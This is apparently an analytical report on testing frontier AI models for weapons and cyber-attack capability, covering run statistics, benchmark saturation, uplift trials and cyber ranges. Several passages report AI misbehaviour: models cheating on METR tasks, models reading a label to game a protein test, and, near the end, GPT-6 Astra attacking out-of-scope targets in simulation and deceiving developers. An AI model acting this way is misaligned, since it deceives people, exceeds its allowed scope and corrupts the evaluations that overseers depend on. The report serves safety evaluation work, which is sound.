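Each method has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

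Suppose a certifier had set a limit of 48 hours. By METR's usual method, the model would pass, because even the top of the interval would be under the limit. If the cheating were excluded, the best estimate would be well over it. A certifier could avoid choosing the convenient answer by fixing the scoring rule before the test and treating the result as inconclusive when reasonable rules disagree this much. It could then close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

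METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI, that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own results, which an auditor would want to check independently.

### How many runs are enough

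Models can give different answers to the same question, so a few runs may be misleading even when the test is run correctly. If a model completes a task in three of ten runs, its measured success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% by the Wilson method, which is commonly used. If the danger threshold were 50%, these ten runs could not show whether the model was above or below it.

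Ten failures in ten runs would be less reassuring than they sound. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten about 5% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs enough runs that a model with a 1% rate would have no more than a 5% chance of failing every time:

*0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299*

To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at a task less than 1% of the time, an auditor would need 299 runs without a single success. Allowing for one success would require planning 473 runs from the start. The auditor could not run 299, see one success and keep adding runs until the result looked acceptable, because that would give the model extra chances to pass. For a limit of 0.1%, the number of runs needed without a success rises to 2,995. A long agent task can take hours and use a lot of computing, so such claims are realistic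 mainly for short tasks.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the conditions match real use. An auditor who ran one laboratory question 299 times would learn little about laboratory work beyond that question. NIST's *New Report* on statistical methods separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, which is harder to estimate. A certificate should state which of the two it reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

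### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the leading models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. Astra scored 42.4% on a similar test, ExploitGym, which left room for higher scores.

A test can saturate well below 100% if its answer key contains errors. A model that knew every correct answer might then score only 90%, and testers could mistake the missing 10% for a lack of ability.

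An easy test can still clear a weak model. STREAM gives an invented example of a multiple-choice test on which novices with a science degree score 60%. A model that scored lower would almost certainly lack expert laboratory knowledge. A higher score would be only slight evidence that the model had this knowledge, so auditors would need to run harder tests. Once every new model scores above 60%, the test can no longer clear any of them.

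### Standards for reporting

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat model, the questions and marking, elicitation, the results, comparisons with people, and the conclusions. Reviewers give each criterion full, half or no credit. To get full credit for explaining its scores, a developer must say which results would show that a dangerous ability was present or absent, and whether it decided this before the test.

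A developer could satisfy STREAM with a bad test, as long as it described the test well enough for readers to see the faults. The developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report if an independent body has seen them and confirms this in the report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* takes a similar approach to biological tests, with separate tiers for what developers should publish, share within trusted networks or disclose only privately.

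NIST's guidance covers a broader range of subjects, but only tests that a computer can run and mark. The draft, which *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced in January 2026, has sections on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. The International Network's guidance builds on this draft and adds more on elicitation. Both are voluntary, and the International Network's guidance leaves out safeguard tests and studies of how much a model helps people, which are two of the most important kinds of evidence for a misuse certificate.

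Reed and two co-authors (2025) used STREAM to compare developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found omissions in all three, though these were among the most detailed reports of that spring. A certifier could accept a low score only if the reporting is complete, since a developer that leaves out the number of attempts or the version tested gives no reason to believe that a stronger test would have had the same result.

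## Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Testers cannot ethically let people make a weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so every CBRN test uses a substitute. The cheapest is a written exam for the model. Testers also have experts question the model, give it long planning and design tasks, and compare people who use it with people who do not. Methods that come closer to what an attacker would do generally cost more. Most of these methods deal with biology.

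### Written tests

One of the most common exams is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). A typical question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so random guessing would succeed at most about once in 16 questions. The exam leaves out explicitly hazardous material and tests the practical knowledge people need when an experiment fails.

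Current models score far higher on this test than specialists. OpenAI measured 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio measured 57.8% for the same model, while 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, part of an online guide to that model's system card. These figures are only roughly comparable because testers use different sets of questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full test as 279 questions and excludes the 172 that need images, while OpenAI used a set of 322.

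OpenAI ran the VCT and three other written tests to judge whether Astra had reached OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns help for novices. It compared each result with a mark based on experts' answers. On three tests, the mark is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. On the fourth, which covers tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people usually learn from experience or colleagues rather than publications), the mark is the score that the experts' most common answers would receive.

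| Written test | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors planted in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors planted in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra beat the expert mark on three of the four tests when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI therefore treats the model as High, as a precaution, but says further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It is considering retiring the last two tests in the table because they may have become too easy.

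The result of the tacit-knowledge test depends on how testers treat refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or sidestepped another 16. OpenAI's method counts those 16 as correct, which gives an upper limit of 90%. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. That method can overstate the ability of a model that refuses mainly the hardest questions. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio noted that two earlier models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its tests. A score from a helpful-only model would usually be better evidence than either adjusted score.

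SecureBio's results also show little recent progress on some kinds of knowledge. One of its exams covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because of their potential use in weapons. Astra scored 65.9% on it, against 66.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Once experts have written the questions, testers can repeat an exam on every new version of a model with little effort. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* argues that only fixed tests like these make it easy to compare results numerically over time and between companies. But a written question already clearly describes what went wrong. A novice in a laboratory would have to notice the problem, describe it to the model and recognise a bad answer.

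### Expert questioning and planning tasks

Red-teaming is closer to a real conversation. Specialists question the model as an attacker might, follow up on vague answers and judge whether the advice is sound. This is slow and expensive because few people have the necessary background. The result also depends on who asks the questions and how long they try, so two rounds of red-teaming are hard to compare.

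Anthropic relies heavily on this kind of evidence to decide whether a model has reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence, points out that this conclusion depends mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming by experts and non-experts. The model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and its technical guidance was poorly calibrated. MCNAIR also believes that Anthropic last introduced a new automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8.

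The verdicts have become harder to reach. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, it also placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2, and chose that model's protections partly because it judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Any error in the Mythos 5 judgement could therefore have carried over to Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of a later model, acknowledges that people could misuse the biological abilities of models at this level to create dangerous weapons.

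In automated planning tasks, an AI agent completes a long assignment instead of answering a person's questions. In Anthropic's version, the agent works through, on paper, the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop this version, according to *SecureBio*, another page of the online guide. Models scored between 0.79 and 1.00, so the tasks are close to saturation. They also cannot test whether a supplier would accept an order or whether the work would succeed.

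SecureBio runs a task that tests one of those obstacles, the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that a version of the model without refusals found a way past certain screening systems, though it would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. The equivalent version of Astra later scored 0.728 on the task, against 0.726 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too small to be evidence of progress. However, Astra also produced the first answer to receive full marks, which is more worrying because an attacker needs only one approach that works. SecureBio's reviewers questioned the efficiency and reliability of the approach in that answer, and were unsure that it would be feasible.

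### Biological design tasks

Experts would benefit most from a model that could predict which biological designs will work, because it would save them many failed experiments. OpenAI uses four tests of this skill as evidence of whether a model reaches its Critical threshold. In a typical test, the model is given some of the measurements from a real experiment and predicts the rest. The experiments are safer stand-ins for dangerous work. Three of the four tests use unpublished data, so the model is unlikely to have seen their answers in training.

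Astra stayed below OpenAI's limit on all four tests. It came closest on a test that involves ranking protein variants, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the true order. A perfect ranking would score 1, and the limit is 0.600. Astra did no better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. It did improve on a test of predicting how small changes affect a protein's function, where its predictions explained 40% of the variation in the results, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol and a limit of 60%.

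The thresholds are much less certain than the scores. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts but describes its thresholds as preliminary and hard to set. The tests are more useful for ruling out an ability than for demonstrating it, because a model that cannot fill in missing measurements probably cannot do the harder work of inventing something new.

Two tests that OpenAI is retiring had other faults. In one, the model had to find the single working protein among five candidates. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out from a label in the software that only one was correct. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored zero, although GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. An auditor should find out why a stronger model did worse before treating the zero as evidence of a lack of ability. In the other test, another AI model's predictions determined the marks, so a high score might have reflected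 skill at copying that model's mistakes.

Anthropic compares its models with people. On a design-related prediction task, Mythos Preview performed better on average than three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists in machine learning and biology, but it did not consistently match the top tenth.

Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two specialised biological models to help design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. This complicates testing, because a general-purpose agent that can operate such a model does not need the skill itself. SecureBio therefore tests whether agents can rebuild biological AI models from published papers. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

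### Trials that compare people

Unlike these tests, a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give only one group the model. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers attribute the difference to the model.

Most trials have assessed only written plans. In 2025, Anthropic gave two groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). With groups this small, one unusually able participant could noticeably change the average. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

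Anthropic ran a virology trial with Mythos Preview in 2026. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without a model to 0.68 for those with an agent version of Mythos Preview. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If any one of those failures would ruin the work, the average plan would still fail.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

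*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied or worked in biological fields.

The researchers assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

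The five tasks were harmless but together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They involved measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Participants received only the goals, so they had to find the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

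The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%). The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures.

AI may have helped most with growing cells. In the full groups, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

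Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Records of participants' activity help explain why the benefit was small. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models could not examine what those participants saw. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that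 it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. That gave the AI industry some influence, though the funders had no authority over the design. Advance registration and blind assessment also made it harder to bias the main result.

### Too few successes to decide

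The trial was too small to prove that the models are safe, as a developer might claim by citing 5.2% against 6.6%, or that they are dangerous, as a critic might claim by citing the 1.42. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

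Suppose a certifier wanted to know whether a model raises the success rate from 5% to 10%. In the expected-harm formula, that would double the number of expected deaths. If the certifier accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each group needs this many people:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430*

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the required chance of detection. The bracket after them measures how much the results would vary by luck, and the divisor is the square of the difference between the two rates. Two groups of 430 would be more than five times the size of the 2025 trial. Participants in that trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. A trial large enough to detect the doubling would need over 125,000 hours.

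The figure of 1.42 should be treated cautiously for other reasons too. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, and the interval is wide enough that AI might make no difference or even lower the chance of success. The figure is also for a single task. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. But Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three central tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the gains did not multiply in this way.

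Real attackers would face different conditions. They would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided, and then combine the separate tasks into one process. But they might work as a team, continue for longer than eight weeks and become better at using AI. They would also have newer models. Participants received GPT-5, the most recent OpenAI model in the trial, only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end.

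No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The closest substitute is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026), a new analysis by SecureBio and RAND of transcripts from the original trial. It reports that the mid-2025 models frequently gave participants incorrect advice and that accuracy has since risen. In one example, a 2026 model recommends the right DNA pieces and method where an older model was wrong. The original result may therefore be a poor guide to current models. However, a novice may be unable to follow correct advice, and only another trial could test that.

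In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. A certifier that used the lab's results would have to consider how much the two companies could influence research on their own models.

### Hands-on skill and materials

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, distinguishes between having a method and being able to carry it out. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a Singaporean report citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, adds that the work requires equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. In the 2025 trial, only nine of 153 people completed the three central tasks, even though the researchers had supplied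 everything needed.

SecureBio's scientists reply that people put too much trust in this barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this view. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. The new analysis of the transcripts also suggests that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, held participants back, and better models can correct bad advice.

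The reply is convincing about basic skills but less so on the point about materials, which no trial has tested. Both barriers could also weaken. Lianhe Zaobao reports that experts are concerned laboratory automation will reduce the skill people need. A certificate that relied on tacit knowledge as a defence would therefore need a date by which someone must check that the assumption still holds.

The sceptics' argument applies mainly to novices, since trained researchers already have the skills and often the equipment. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says AI amplifies the expertise such people already have, according to *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report by Digi24 relaying The Guardian. The report describes misuse by established organisations as the more immediate risk.

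In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases that fit that concern, in which researchers outside the United States had used Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some had found ways around Claude's refusals, and Anthropic banned the accounts. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone do not show that anyone wanted a weapon.

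### Chemical weapons

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for its whole biological and chemical category. Two experts with experience in chemical weapons defence red-teamed Mythos Preview for Anthropic. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks in about a page, and biological risks in around ten.

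Biological tests can stand in for chemical ones when a model scores high, but they are a poor substitute when it scores low. Astra's biological scores were enough to trigger the High safeguards for the whole category, so a separate chemical test would not have changed that decision. But OpenAI also decided that Astra was below Critical because of its scores on biological design tests, and a model could be poor at predicting how proteins behave but good at chemistry. To claim that a model is below Critical for chemical weapons, a certifier would need separate chemical tests, such as expert red-teaming and design problems with harmless compounds.

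### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Testing for help with nuclear weapons poses an unusual difficulty because many of the correct answers are state secrets. A company without access to them cannot write a full answer key. Outside experts with clearance could mark the model's replies, but even telling the company which replies were right could confirm secret information. Anthropic says the sensitivity of the subject makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

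In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The department already had servers for Top Secret material in a cloud run by Amazon Web Services. The NNSA tested successive Claude models there, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. This arrangement lets people who know the answers test the model while keeping the questions and replies inside the secure system. A certifier without clearance could at least require the agency to state which version it tested, when it did so and what question it set out to answer.

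The partners also built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it should be able to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. FedScoop reports that the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and that the developers tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, rather than real conversations, to protect users' privacy. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and has deployed the classifier.

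This figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. With 300 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 98%, and real users may phrase their questions differently. The figure also doesn't show how many of the errors were missed dangers and how many were false alarms.

Even a 4% error rate can produce many false alarms when concerning conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are concerning, and that the classifier labels both concerning and harmless ones correctly 96% of the time. It would catch 96 of the 100 but also flag about 40,000 harmless conversations. Only about one flagged conversation in 420 would be concerning, so the company would need another way to tell which ones were.

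Critics doubt that there is much risk to guard against. The article that Briefly summarises points out that the original nuclear science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. Nuclear material is also hard to obtain, which is why METR left nuclear weapons out of its example thresholds.

The point about materials is stronger than the example of North Korea. North Korea's success without AI shows that AI is unnecessary, but AI might still have saved it time or mistakes. Without nuclear material, even perfect advice does not produce a bomb. The risk from a chatbot is therefore probably lower for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, at least where small groups are concerned. That is a reason to spend less on nuclear tests, but the NNSA, unlike outsiders without clearance, can judge whether a model reveals anything new about weapon design.

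The critics' argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and do not need the material for a nuclear bomb. A certifier could still follow METR and leave them out because their expected death toll is low. It should then say so, since a certificate for "CBRN" would otherwise imply that the tests covered them.

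## Testing for cyber-attack capability

Cyber testers, unlike weapons testers, can let a model carry out the harmful act itself, as long as the target is a practice network. They give models isolated puzzles to solve, software to search for flaws, and whole simulated networks to attack. They could also study people who attack with a model's help. Each method leaves out part of a real attack, and in 2026 several tests went wrong because the agents reached real organisations.

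### Isolated puzzles

Most puzzles use a format from hacking competitions called capture the flag. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Marking is simple because the model either returns the right flag or doesn't.

No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest puzzles, while Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the gap between the models, so these scores are weak evidence of which model is better. GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes to solve a puzzle that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

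Each puzzle tests one skill and is built to contain a weakness. A real attacker may have to search hundreds of systems to find a weakness, then use it to reach something valuable.

### How quickly models are improving

AISI also uses such tasks to measure progress. Like METR, it calculates a time horizon, but for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this horizon was 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

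AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the trend. In November 2025, AISI thought the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The difference is large over a year:

*2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8, and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9*

A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks give a similar figure of 4.2 months.

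Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. AISI's test set includes only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so AISI could not measure either model's limit.

AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare old and new models. Without that cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap is sensible for tracking a trend, but a certifier who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do should raise it.

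### Finding and reproducing software flaws

In a reproduction test, the model is given a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench in a test of this kind. For the newer version, OpenAI chose 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, flaws the software's makers don't yet know about.

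OpenAI is reporting the two flaws to the people who maintain the software. An auditor could face the same situation, so before the test begins, the auditor would need a secure way to store such findings and a procedure for reporting them. Otherwise, the test could endanger everyone who uses the software.

Discovery tests give the model real products and an objective, but no known flaw to start from. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes one such test, FrontierCyber. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, although most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved. Neither model solved any in the top category. Astra also found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems.

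These tests are more realistic than puzzles, but a low score is harder to interpret. The testers did not plant a flaw, so they may not know whether the product has one that anyone could find. A model could fail because it lacks skill or because the product is well made. Even a success covers only part of an attack, since the attacker still has to find a victim that uses the product and get past the victim's other defences.

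### Attacks on a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers measure how well an AI system can carry out attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The table shows the results AISI published for this range and two others in 2026.

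| Range | What the model faces | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
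| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and the scores were still rising at that limit.

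Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another. A model would complete 30% of its attempts if it passed each step 96.3% of the time, and 60% if it passed each step 98.4% of the time:

*0.963³² ≈ 0.30, and 0.984³² ≈ 0.60*

A gain of two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate. An auditor should report the average number of steps completed as well as the number of full completions, because a model that often fails near the end may need only a slight improvement to succeed. With ten runs each, the rise from three to six completions could also be partly luck.

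Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The April version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. An auditor could avoid this problem by starting some runs at a later step. A newer version with the same product name completed the attack about a month later, which is a good reason for a certificate to identify the exact version.

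Both of these ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. They have no active defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) introduced the range on 1 December. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. It also had software that automatically detects attacks on individual computers.

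AISI told the model to obtain an administrator's credential for the company's research systems and gave it no hints. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the Astra models designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

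GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, an attacker with $10,000 could afford almost 60 attempts. Twelve successes in twelve runs give 95% confidence that the model's true success rate is above about 78%, though only under the conditions of the test.

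Those conditions favoured the models. The range had no security staff to notice the attack and respond. Its software lacked recent updates, and AISI had switched off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The results therefore show what the models can do once they have access to a network, but provide little evidence about how well they can break into one.

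Other conditions held the models back. AISI gave them no internet access, and thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That reasonably describes the models' skills, but it would be a misleading estimate of their success against real companies, where a security team might stop some of the attacks.

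Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, made a similar distinction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he said the results do not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, because many have weak security.

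A certifier could no longer claim that the two Astra models lack serious attack ability, so any certificate would have to depend on their safeguards. AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. The results also leave AISI without a range hard enough to distinguish the models by completion rate. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans a new version that separately tests what a model can do from outside and inside the network.

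Active defenders would be the most useful addition to these tests. An auditor could then count the runs in which the model reached its goal before the defenders shut it out. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack lasts more than 15 hours, which leaves time to respond if someone notices it early.

### People helped by a model

All of these tests measure what a model can do alone. Criminals could also use a model as an assistant, and the American state laws mostly leave such attacks out of their definition of catastrophic risk. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

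Researchers could measure this with a randomised trial like the one on laboratory work, with both groups attacking the same range. Testers can reset a simulated network after each attempt, so the trial would mainly require participants' time. If 100 people each spent 20 hours on The Last Ones, the total would be 2,000 hours, less than a tenth of the time participants spent in the 2025 laboratory trial.

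Such a trial would probably be most informative for models that fail when working alone. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, but an experienced hacker might have helped it past the point where it got stuck. For the Astra models, the autonomous result already gives a rough minimum for what a person could do with them, because a novice with an unrestricted copy and access to a similar network could state the goal and let the model work.

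Reports of real attacks are weaker evidence than a trial. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The increase is worrying, but it could partly reflect better detection or reporting. The reports also don't show how many attackers would have succeeded without AI.

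### Attacks on request and attacks nobody asked for

A model's ability to attack when told to is different from its tendency to attack without being asked. Testers measure the ability by telling the model to attack a permitted target, and the tendency by giving it a task with limits and checking whether it oversteps them.

In September 2026, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the limits of a security exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra's actions could not affect anything real. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers and looked especially for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people will install.

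Astra carried out a full attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to permit only listed local targets, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

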